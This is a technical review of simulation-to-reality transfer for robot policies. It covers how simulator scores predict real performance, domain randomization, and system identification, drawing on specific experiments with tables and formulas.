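|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations | 51% | 39% |
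| Real demonstrations | 21% | 63% |

Policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded more often on the real robot than in the simulator in all six cases. Policies trained on simulated demonstrations did better in the simulator in three cases, never succeeded in either setting in one, and did slightly better on the real robot in the two dish-stacking cases. Selection may have raised their simulator scores, because Ranawaka and colleagues tested these policies in the simulator every 1,000 training steps and ran the best version on the robot.

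So whether simulation overestimates or underestimates a policy depends largely on where the policy was trained. A policy adapts to the images and contacts in its training data and usually performs worse when they change. This fits Hickok's results, in which simulation overestimated every policy. Gervet and colleagues' modular system is an exception, because faulty scans made its simulated task harder than the real one.

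X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives another example of a policy trained on real data that did worse in simulation. The company tested one policy on eight tasks and reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, which give credit for partial progress. Because each data point is a task, the correlation measures whether the simulator makes the right tasks difficult, not whether it ranks policies correctly. The correlation for complete success was lower, at 0.74, because the policy did poorly in simulation on three tasks that need precision. It placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones.

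Even where the success rates were close, the policy behaved differently in simulation and on the robot. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. In the recorded examples, the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot needed about ten tries. X Square Robot saw similar retries in nearly every simulated episode. Retrying worked for the spoon because a missed grasp did no harm, but it didn't work for the glasses because their legs could fold after a bad placement, leaving the policy in a situation it had not learned to handle.

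If policies trained on real data do badly in simulation partly because it is unfamiliar, a little training there should make the simulated scores more useful. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests this idea with five policies, three simulators and 1,115 real runs. Before fine-tuning, the average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Earlier tests had found that SIMPLER ranked policies well, so a simulator that works for one set of robots and policies may not work for another. Lightly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.875 and cut its MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Too much fine-tuning made the simulated results less useful, probably because the policies began to repeat fixed movements.

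The same issue complicates a comparison between SimFoundry and PolaRiS, an earlier reconstruction system. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in PolaRiS, the average correlation with the real results was about 0.31. But they skipped the brief fine-tuning on simulated data that PolaRiS normally includes before testing. Most of the scores were close to zero, and on one task every policy scored zero, so that task had no correlation to calculate. The result supports SimFoundry's advantage for policies without this fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how PolaRiS performs when used as intended.

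SimFoundry's high average correlation is also based on few policies. Each of the three harder tasks has only three policies, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. With three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores, the correlation would be 0.88 or higher about 16% of the time.

### When more simulated runs add nothing

A developer might have time for 60 real runs and thousands of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim. Let $Y_i$ be the real score and $f_i$ the simulated score in the $i$-th of $n$ paired trials, and let $f'_1, \dots, f'_N$ be the scores from $N$ extra simulated runs. The simplest version of the method estimates the policy's average real score as

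$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f'_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average error seen in the paired trials. If the simulator's scores are always 20 points too high, the second term subtracts those 20 points. Extra simulated runs make the first term more precise but not the second.

Simulation helps only if the difference $Y - f$ between the real and simulated scores varies less from case to case than the real score $Y$ does. If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Here $\rho$ is the correlation across objects and starting positions for a single policy, so a high correlation across policies does not guarantee a high $\rho$.

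Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated runs to 60 paired trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their measure, this saved over 25% of the hardware trials. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and saved just over 20%. They tried up to 50,000 extra simulated runs for that policy, but the benefit levelled off within 5,000.

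They then removed one of the second policy's four starting positions, the hardest both in simulation and in reality. Across the remaining three, the correlation was about −0.05, and extra simulated runs did not narrow the interval. Most of the original correlation therefore seems to have come from the difference between the hard position and the three easier ones. Within the easier positions, the simulator did not usefully predict which attempts would go badly on the real robot.

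### From ranking policies to predicting one run

A simulator can rank policies well even when its errors make it bad at predicting a single run. If the simulated bin is too heavy, most policies will score too high on the bin tasks. Much of that error cancels out when we compare the policies, but all of it remains when we predict how one policy will do on one attempt.

A simulator can match a robot's average success rates without predicting which episodes will succeed. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of episodes and policy B in 50%, both in simulation and in reality, but the episodes each policy fails in simulation are unrelated to those it fails in reality. The simulator then ranks the policies correctly, and neither has a performance gap. Yet if B succeeds in a simulated rehearsal of an episode, its chance of succeeding in the real one is still 50%.

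In Hickok's study, the simulator correctly ranked GR00T N1.7 third of five, but only 32% of the policy's simulated successes repeated on the real arm, compared with 74% for the top-ranked agent. These percentages could serve as rough forecasts for the same policies on similar layouts, but calculating them took 45 real runs per policy. An engineer could not use them to predict the percentage for a new policy on a new machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other equipment, notes that researchers rarely measure whether each simulated success transfers.

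Repeating a simulated trial under slightly different conditions might help separate reliable successes from lucky ones. Badithela and colleagues did something similar, averaging each simulated score over 20 starting points within a 2 cm square, but the correlation among the three easier positions was still −0.05. They describe predicting the real outcome from one specific starting position as extremely challenging, partly because repeated real trials from the same position can end differently.

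## Experiments with domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy in so many varied simulators that it can't depend on the details of any one. This is meant to reduce the effect of simulator errors before the policy runs on the real robot, whereas paired trials measure those errors only afterward. Because domain randomization needs no practice on the real robot, it is attractive for a first real attempt.

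### How the training works

The engineers first list the quantities that may differ between the simulator and reality, and choose a range for each. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a two-armed robot on wheels to do kitchen tasks such as putting a mug in the sink. Their list has about 40 entries, including these:

| Quantity | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of an object | 0.1 to 0.5 kg |
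| Static friction of an object | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Camera position | Standard deviation of 3 cm |
| Camera angle | Up to 5° either way |
| Brightness of the light | 0.35 to 2.8 times the standard value |
| Cabinet height | 85 cm on average, standard deviation of 3 cm |
| Shape of a mug | 80 models |
| Robot's starting position | Anywhere in the room without a collision |

With reinforcement learning, training then repeats four steps:

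1. Draw a value for every quantity on the list and set up a simulator with those values.
2. Run the policy in that simulator for one episode, without giving it the values.
3. Update the policy from the rewards it earned.
4. Draw new values and start again.

The aim is to find the policy with the best average score over the whole range of randomized simulations. Some robots learn by imitation instead. Baik and Lee used motion-planning software to generate demonstrations in randomly varied kitchens, then trained a policy to copy them.

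One way a policy can cope with the variation is to use a single behaviour that works across the whole range. Suppose an arm has to flick a puck so that it slides 50 cm and stops within 3 cm of a target. The puck slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its launch speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A speed chosen for one value of $\mu$ still works if the friction is up to about 6% higher or lower. If the engineers vary friction by 5% either way, the policy therefore needs only one speed.

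If engineers vary the friction coefficient $\mu$ by 50%, no single flick speed works across the whole range, so the policy has to estimate $\mu$. A policy with memory can do this if it gets a second flick, because it can use the distance the puck slid the first time. Engineers often use a recurrent network for the memory, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next. The network's weights stay fixed on the real robot, but its behaviour adapts to new observations. This only helps if the first flick does no lasting harm.

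### From a wheeled robot to a Rubik's cube

Domain randomization goes back to work in the 1990s on evolving robot programs. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in simulations with no noise, realistic noise at the measured level, and twice that level. The controllers evolved with realistic noise transferred best. With the other levels, evolution could produce behaviours that scored well in the simulator but could not work on the robot. Two years later, in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi proposed randomly varying every feature of the simulation that the controller should not rely on.

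Josh Tobin and colleagues established the modern name in their 2017 paper, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, in camera images. Their simulated training images were deliberately unrealistic, with random colours and patterns on every surface and random camera and light positions. On real images, the network's position estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using those estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials, some in heavy clutter. The network only located the object, while conventional software planned the arm's movements, so the experiment tested whether the method could overcome differences in appearance, not in physics.

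Xue Bin Peng and colleagues tested physics later the same year, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their policy controlled a robot arm that pushed a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's segments, the puck's friction, the time between commands and the sensor noise. They also trained policies with some of these held fixed:

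| Policy | Varied in training | Real trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | Nothing | 10 | 0% |
| Without memory | Everything | 12 | 67% |
| With memory | Everything | 28 | 89% |
| With memory | Everything except arm masses | 22 | 64% |
| With memory | Everything except puck friction | 27 | 48% |
| With memory | Everything except command timing | 17 | 29% |
| With memory | Everything except sensor noise | 12 | 25% |

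The policy trained without randomization never succeeded on the real arm. With randomization, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials and the one without memory in 67% of 12, which are too few trials to be confident that memory helped. Removing either the timing variation or the sensor noise lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points, even though most of the 95 parameters still varied.

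In 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, applied the method to a harder problem in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. A human-like robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. OpenAI ran ten trials on the real hand for each version of the training:

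| Varied in training | Median targets reached | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Everything except physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| Everything except stand-ins for unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |

The simulation roughly imitated effects that the physics engine left out, such as delays, play in the motors and random pushes on the block. Even with everything varied in training, the hand reached anywhere from 1 to 50 targets in individual trials, so its performance in any one trial was unreliable.

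Memory made a large difference. A policy without it reached a median of only 3.5 targets with the same randomization. The network with memory had evidently learned to infer the block's size, because after five seconds of simulated handling, OpenAI could predict from the contents of its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. Randomization also lengthened training from about three years of simulated experience to about 100.

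OpenAI had chosen the ranges for the block by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the ranges during training. Each range starts as a single value. The training program regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy performs. It widens the range by a fixed step if the average result is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower threshold. The simulators therefore become more varied only as the policy learns to handle them. People still decide which parameters to include.

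Conventional software computed the solution to the Rubik's Cube, and the policy had to carry out the moves with one robot hand. Sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces. In ten trials with a scramble that takes 26 face turns to undo, the best policy solved the cube twice and got at least halfway six times. OpenAI reported these results as success rates of 20% for the hardest scrambles and 60% for easier ones that take 15 turns.

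A policy trained with hand-picked ranges typically managed two steps (turns of a face or of the whole cube) and never got halfway. The best policy used automatic ranges, but it also trained for much longer. A policy with automatic ranges and less training typically managed three steps and never got halfway either. The best policy's improvement may therefore owe as much to the extra training as to the automatic ranges.

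### Which variations matter

The early experiments usually varied many things at once. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, used more than 10,000 real trials to separate them. They trained a vision-language-action model on simulated demonstrations of five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. Only the varied features changed between versions. Averaged over the five tasks, the real success rates were:

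| Varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial features helped most, although the table moved up or down by at most 3 cm and the camera shifted by at most 1 cm. The backgrounds, by contrast, came from a library of 11,000 textures. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. Even with all five features varied, the success rate depended heavily on the task, at 63% for stacking bowls and 12% for the hammer task.

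Changing the camera position at every simulation step instead of once per episode added about 6 percentage points on average. Changing the background at every step had a similar benefit. Per-step changes suit features that the policy should ignore. They would be a poor way to vary an object's weight for a policy with memory, because the policy could no longer learn that the weight stays the same from one step to the next.

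Reinforcement learning in simulation helped even without randomization. When Jin and colleagues added it to the training of a similar model, using a single, unvaried simulator, the model's real-world success rate rose from 6% to 33%. Varying the simulator during this stage raised the rate further, to 43%.

*AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that spatial variation mattered most, though with far fewer trials. The robot had to put a banana on a plate. The strongest policy succeeded in 5 of 10 real trials when training varied object positions, backgrounds and lighting, but in only 1 of 10 when positions stayed fixed.

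None of Jin and colleagues' five features changes the physics, which matters more when a robot digs. Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, trained a policy for a 12-ton excavator that removes buried objects. They tested the contribution of each group of features in simulation only, on seven shapes of object:

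| Varied in training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Soil, objects and camera | 91% |
| Everything except camera properties | 77% |
| Everything except object properties | 69% |
| Everything except soil properties | 61% |
| Only irrelevant features, such as the object's starting position | 33% |

The simulator used for these tests varied all three groups, so a policy trained on one kind of soil always encountered unfamiliar soil. The results show how well each policy tolerates variation, which may differ from how well it transfers. Kadokawa and colleagues compared only the two extremes on the real excavator. The fully randomized policies succeeded in more than 90% of trials, and those trained with only irrelevant variation succeeded in fewer than 20%. This supports randomization as a whole but doesn't show which part of it was needed on the real machine.

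### When the ranges are too wide

Very wide ranges can make a policy fail, even though they may seem safe to engineers, who often don't know the real values. In the puck example, suppose friction varies by 50% either way and the arm gets only one flick. The speed that works in the most simulators is the right one for a table with 41% more friction than the middle value, because a 3 cm tolerance allows for more variation in $\mu$ when $\mu$ is large. Even this speed succeeds in only 17% of the simulators. If the real friction is in the middle of the range, the puck slides 70 cm and misses. Training with a 5% range around that middle value would have produced a policy that hits the target.

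If the reward penalizes failure much more than slowness, the policy with the best average performance may be cautious. For example, a walking robot trained on surfaces from ice to rubber might take short, slow steps on all of them. With memory, it could speed up after sensing how slippery the floor is, but its first steps would still have to be safe on ice.

The cart-pole experiments by Xu and Tran may show on a real machine that too much randomization can hurt performance. After their first controller broke the cart's wheel, they smoothed the motor commands and compared several kinds of training. Of the new controllers, only the one trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5% swung the pole upright in the laboratory. Controllers trained with larger sets of parameters, varied by up to 10%, failed, as did those trained without randomization.

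These failures were hard to predict from simulation. A controller trained with every physical parameter varied got the pole upright in all 100 simulated runs with almost no disturbance, but on the real machine one such controller swung the pole for 200 seconds without getting it upright. The experiments can't establish that the wide ranges caused the failures, because Xu and Tran changed the number of parameters and the size of the ranges together, and in one case also how gradually the ranges widened during training. They also describe the evidence as coming from a limited set of tests.

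Li and colleagues isolated a single range, the area in which the banana could lie during training. In the real tests, it always lay within a 10 cm window. Adding up the results of the four policies that ever succeeded gives:

| Training window | Simulated demonstrations | Real successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 7 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 12 |
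| 30 cm | 2,700 | 11 |

Training on a somewhat wider area than the real one seems to have helped, but the benefit stopped at 20 cm. The wider areas also came with more demonstrations, which could explain the earlier gains. The drop from 12 to 11 is a single trial, so the results show a plateau rather than a decline.

A broadly trained policy may be useful even if it performs worse in a given place than a policy trained there. Baik and Lee compared their simulation-trained policy with a policy fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task, all recorded in one mock kitchen. In that kitchen, the simulation-trained policy succeeded in 38 of 100 trials and the fine-tuned policy in 58. In a pantry that neither had seen, the simulation-trained policy succeeded in 26 of 60 trials and the fine-tuned policy in 3. In a real home, the simulation-trained policy succeeded in 9 of 20 trials and the fine-tuned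 policy in none. But Baik and Lee had also matched their simulator to measurements of the robot and generated many different kitchen layouts, and they did not test the randomized features separately. The comparison therefore supports their approach as a whole but does not show how much randomization contributed.

### Effects that nobody varied

Randomization varies only the parameters that engineers list, so the proofs may not cover a real system with an unlisted effect. Automatic randomization has the same limit because it widens the ranges of listed parameters but doesn't add new ones. Kadokawa and colleagues, for instance, trained on level ground with rigid objects, and they say that handling slopes or objects that bend or break would require extending the simulation.

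Broad variation may also protect against effects the simulator leaves out, because a policy responds to its sensor readings, whatever caused them. If a flexing table makes a box move slightly less than expected, the readings can look the same as those from higher friction, which the policy has already been trained on.

Kadokawa and colleagues simulated soil as cubes about 20 cm wide, weighing 10 to 30 kg each. Real soil is very different, but when they varied the cubes' mass, the bucket's simulated paths covered the range they recorded on the real excavator.

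In Jin and colleagues' study, varying the table height during training unexpectedly helped policies cope with changed lighting more than varying the lighting did. In real tests with changed lighting, policies trained with varied lighting succeeded in 17% of 360 trials. Policies trained with only the table height varied succeeded in 32%, compared with 8% for policies trained without any variation. OpenAI's hand could also still manipulate the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, neither of which was part of its training, but these were demonstrations without measured success rates.

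Domain randomization does not protect a policy from every difference between simulation and reality. When OpenAI removed the stand-ins for unmodelled effects from the block-turning training, the median number of targets reached fell from 13 to 2, although the physical parameters still varied. The success rate of Peng and colleagues' policy fell from 89% to 29% when its training did not vary timing. Varying mass and friction does not prepare a policy for commands that take effect late. In Jin and colleagues' hammer task, irrelevant objects on the real table reduced success to 0 of 60 for every combination of varied features, even when the training scenes included such objects.

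Domain randomization therefore prepares a policy for an effect the simulator omits only when that effect resembles something that varied in training. Engineers can check this for effects they know about. Random pushes during training, like those OpenAI used, offer some protection against unknown effects because they don't depend on a particular cause. But pushes in random directions tend to cancel out over time, whereas a bent axle pulls a robot to the same side at every step.

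## Experiments with system identification and corrected simulators

System identification means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. This makes the simulator more accurate, whereas domain randomization trains the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors. System identification needs real data. Engineers can collect component data, such as recordings of how a motor responds to commands, before the first real attempt at a task. Task data come from running the task itself, so a method that needs them cannot support that first attempt.

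### Fitting a simulator to recordings

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fit simulators of walking robots in four steps:

1. Hang the robot in the air, send its joints a sequence of target positions and record how they move.
2. Send the same targets to the simulated robot.
3. Measure the difference between the two movements.
4. Change the simulator's parameters and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the difference stops shrinking.

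If $q_i^{\text{real}}$ and $q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)$ are the real and simulated joint positions at moment $i$, the search looks for the parameters $p$ with the smallest average squared error over all $k$ moments:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2$$

A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for all commands. The program tries 4,096 sets of values at once, then draws new sets close to the best ones. The search takes 10 to 24 hours, but each recording lasts only 20 to 60 seconds.

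Fitting a single parameter is easy. Suppose an arm launches a puck at 1 m/s and the puck stops after 17.0 cm. The simulated puck slides $v^2/(2\mu g)$, so we can try several values of the friction coefficient $\mu$:

| Friction coefficient | Simulated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25.5 cm | 8.5 cm |
| 0.25 | 20.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| 0.30 | 17.0 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 0.35 | 14.6 cm | −2.4 cm |

The best-fitting friction coefficient is 0.30. Suppose the arm may reach only an unknown fraction $c$ of the commanded speed. The distance becomes $c^2v^2/(2\mu g)$, which depends on $c$ and $\mu$ only through the ratio $c^2/\mu$. A friction coefficient of 0.30 with no loss of speed gives the same distance as 0.243 with a 10% loss. This holds at every commanded speed, so recording more distances can't distinguish the two explanations.

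The ambiguity is harmless if the task is to slide pucks across the same table, because both fits predict the same distances. But if the task is to rest the puck on a board tilted by 15°, the fits predict different outcomes. With a friction of 0.30 the puck stays put up to 16.7°, and with 0.243 it starts to slide at 13.7° (assuming that friction is the same at rest and in motion). Timing the slides would distinguish the two fits, since the puck stops after 0.34 seconds with the higher friction and 0.38 seconds with the lower.

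Bjelonic and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their model. Ignoring dry friction, a joint's motion stays the same if its inertia, its damping and both settings of its position controller all double. They therefore treat the controller settings as known and fit only the other parameters. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) instead addresses ambiguity by searching for motion commands that make the recordings as informative as possible about the unknown parameters. On a commercial four-legged robot and a commercial humanoid, the resulting policies followed their targets more accurately than policies trained with domain randomization.

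A good fit also doesn't prove that the simulator has the right mechanism. Bjelonic and colleagues tested one motor on a bench with attachments of known inertia. With the motor's built-in compensation software switched off, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15% with a weight attached. With the software on, every fitted value was too high by about half the motor's own inertia, because the fit represented an effect of the software as extra inertia.

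### Measuring motors and delays

The early successes with walking robots relied on data about the robots' individual components. For *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took apart a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They measured and weighed its pieces and estimated how motor torque depends on current. To measure delay, they sent a motor a very short pulse and timed how long the computer took to register the movement. The delay was 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy, whereas the original simulator had none.

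The real robot fell immediately when it ran a policy trained in the original simulator. With a motor model and a delay added to the simulator, a policy learned to gallop at 1.34 m/s in simulation and reached 1.18 m/s on the robot.

They also tested whether randomization could replace the measurements. For each version of the simulator, they trained 100 trotting controllers and ran the best three on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained on the original simulator did poorly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. Controllers trained on the improved simulator with the same pushes performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. When the simulator left out either the motor model or the delay, the controllers failed.

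Some motors are too complicated to describe with a few equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, whose motors drive the joints through springs. They trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors, and used this actuator network in place of the simulator's motor model. The rest of the simulator used ordinary physics.

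The training data came from less than four minutes of simple scripted stepping while someone pushed the robot around. All 12 joints have the same type of motor, so pooling their data gave more than a million samples. On fresh data from the same kind of motion, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that delivers its torque instantly. On data from the trained walking policy, the network's error rose to 0.97 because the policy moved the joints in ways the script had not.

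Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot, and one reached 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than the robot's previous record. Policies trained with the ideal motor fell before completing a step, as did policies trained with a conventional motor model that the researchers had tuned by hand for more than a week.

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained a policy to get up after a fall, and it succeeded on its first attempt on the hardware, even though the motor data came from a different activity. This is a success in the most demanding sense of transfer, but it is only one attempt. The policy later got up from all nine starting positions they tested, after they relaxed the limits on joint speed to improve its success rate.

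Bjelonic and colleagues worked with a later version of ANYmal and two other four-legged robots. Unlike the actuator network, their method does not need torque sensors. Policies trained in the fitted simulators, without randomizing the robots' own physics, walked on all three robots with no further training. Training still varied the ground's friction and shape, which cannot be inferred from recordings of a robot hanging in the air. ANYmal used 32% less energy over the same distance than in the group's earlier work with an actuator network, but the group had also changed the reward to save energy, so the fitted simulator may not account for the whole reduction.

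### Correcting the simulator with runs of the task

Motor measurements do not help much with a soft rope. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, had a robot arm swing a peg on a rope into a slanted hole. They could not measure the rope's shape during the swing, so they could not set the simulator to the same state and compare single steps. They compared whole runs instead, in a loop called SimOpt:

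1. Train a policy on simulators drawn from a range of parameter values.
2. Run it three times on the real robot.
3. Run it in simulators with many different values, and shift the range towards those that best reproduce the real runs.
4. Retrain on the new range.

Each shift is limited in size, because the real runs show only how the current policy behaves. On its first real runs, the arm missed the hole. After one update it came close, and after two it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A second robot had to open a drawer. At first it pushed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced its gripper open, but after one update it succeeded in all 20 trials.

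SimOpt needed only six real runs for the peg task and three for the drawer task to correct the simulator. But these runs were also the policies' first real attempts, and the policies failed at both tasks, so the method is unsuitable where a first failure would destroy the machine.

When the simulator leaves out a mechanism that no parameter can supply, engineers can add a residual model, a learned correction that makes its predictions fit real data. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two designs. If $f(s,a)$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state from state $s$ and command $a$, the correction can change either the prediction or the command:

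$$f(s,a) + r(s,a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f\big(s,\;a + \Delta(s,a)\big)$$

Researchers have used residual models for soft robots and for fast quadrotors, including in drone racing. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the commands sent to a simulated humanoid robot, the 1.35 m Unitree G1. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the learned correction weakens the commands before they reach the simulated legs. The researchers then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and run it on the real robot without the correction.

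To compare the designs, they first used a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. They recorded motions there, replayed the same commands in the training simulator and measured how far the body's position drifted from the recording:

| Correction | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 mm | 33 mm | 81 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 19 mm | 32 mm | 78 mm |
| Learned correction to predictions | 24 mm | 37 mm | 68 mm |
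| Learned correction to commands | 20 mm | 27 mm | 38 mm |

Correcting the commands halved the drift after one second but did not change it after a quarter of a second. Fitting parameters barely helped, but the fit covered only the torso's mass, its center of mass and the joint controllers' settings. It did not include joint friction or delay, which Bjelonic and colleagues fit.

Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips of the real robot performing motions such as jumping and kicking, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only four ankle joints, for which 100 clips were enough. For a kick that was among the recorded motions, the average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 mm. The team tested only the corrected and uncorrected policies on the real robot, so the other two corrections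 in the table have no real-world results.

### Rebuilding a scene from a video

System identification usually concerns physics, but a policy that uses camera images also needs a simulator that looks right. Real-to-sim reconstruction methods such as SimFoundry build a simulation of a particular real scene from images, video or measurements. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses real-to-sim reconstruction to train policies.

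One system starts with about a minute of hand-held video of a robot's workspace. It represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which it adjusts until the cloud matches the video from every angle. It finds the robot in the scan and uses the robot's known dimensions to set the scale. It models each movable object from a few photographs. A language model then turns an instruction such as "put the fruits on the plate" into goals that a planning program can check, and the planner works out arm movements that achieve them. The system varies the objects' positions, discards attempts that fail, and renders the rest as training images.

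The images are realistic, but the physics is deliberately simple. It includes only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface, and everything else in the scene is purely visual.

Sato and colleagues used the generated demonstrations to fine-tune two vision-language-action models and compared them with versions fine-tuned on demonstrations by a person steering the real arm. Each version had 15 real trials per task:

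| Task | Model | 100 human demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | π0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Block into bowl | SmolVLA | 11 | 12 |
| Two fruits onto plate | π0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Two fruits onto plate | SmolVLA | 4 | 1 |

The generated data did better by one trial in three cases and worse by three trials in the fourth, so both totals were 40 successes out of 60. Ten times as many generated demonstrations therefore worked about as well as the human ones. They also took little human work. The system needs 36 minutes to prepare the block task and 95 minutes to prepare the fruit task, mostly for planning, and then a few seconds per demonstration. It becomes faster than human demonstration after 73 demonstrations for the block and 168 for the fruit.

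No one has to perform the task on the real robot to produce this training data, so the method can help a robot attempt a task for the first time. But both models had already learned from large datasets from other robots, and picking up rigid objects from a table tolerates some error. Sato and colleagues leave soft objects, hinged objects and tasks with more complicated contact to future work.

### Measurement compared with randomization

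Time on a real robot is limited, so engineers must decide how much of it to spend on measurement. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this question in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* using a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a hidden mass and length, stood in for the real pendulum. They estimated these two values from runs with random motor commands, then trained policies either on the estimated values or on a range around them. The score is a sum of penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

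Policies trained at the initial guess, without measurement, scored −771. Five measurement runs raised the score to about −420, ten to −344, and fifty to only −337. With any real data, randomizing around the estimate never helped, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Policies trained with randomization over every plausible mass and length, a range that included the true values, scored −749, hardly better than those trained at the initial guess.

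The number of runs needed depends on sensor noise. With half the noise, about five runs were enough, and with twice the noise it took closer to fifty. The estimates were still inaccurate after the levelling-off. After fifty runs, the combined error in mass and length had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64.

This experiment's design favours measurement. Only two values were unknown, and the training simulator could match the stand-in for reality exactly. Policies trained over a wide range may also have needed longer training, and the standard form of the training algorithm gives a policy no memory with which to adapt. Rizvi and Tomar limit their conclusion to parameters that engineers can identify, and expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator lacks a mechanism.

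### Whether a more detailed simulator is better

More detail in the simulator can make transfer worse. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained navigation policies for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The detailed simulators calculated leg torques and foot contacts 240 times a second. The simple one had no leg physics. Once a second, it moved the robot directly to where the commanded velocity would take it, unless something was in the way. They then tested the policies in a furnished lobby and its simulated replica, with 15 real episodes for each type:

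| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Habitat) | 93% | 100% |
| Detailed (Habitat) | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed (iGibson) | 20% | 67% |

One reason is that the simple simulator runs faster. In a comparison using another robot, it gave policies ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. Another reason is that policies adapted to the details of the physics they trained on. With the same robot, the success rate of policies trained in the detailed version of Habitat fell from 50% to 22% when they ran in the detailed version of iGibson.

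The detailed simulators were not necessarily more accurate, either. Boston Dynamics does not publish the software that moves Spot's legs, so these simulators had to use a different leg controller, which introduced error. The simple simulator avoided this error by leaving the legs out.

Making the simple simulator somewhat more accurate still helped. Truong and colleagues measured the difference between Spot's commanded and actual velocity 6,000 times in an empty room, and added similar errors to the simulator. These measurements are component data, since the robot was not navigating around anything. The success rate was already 100%, but a score for taking short paths rose from 83% to 88 or 89%.

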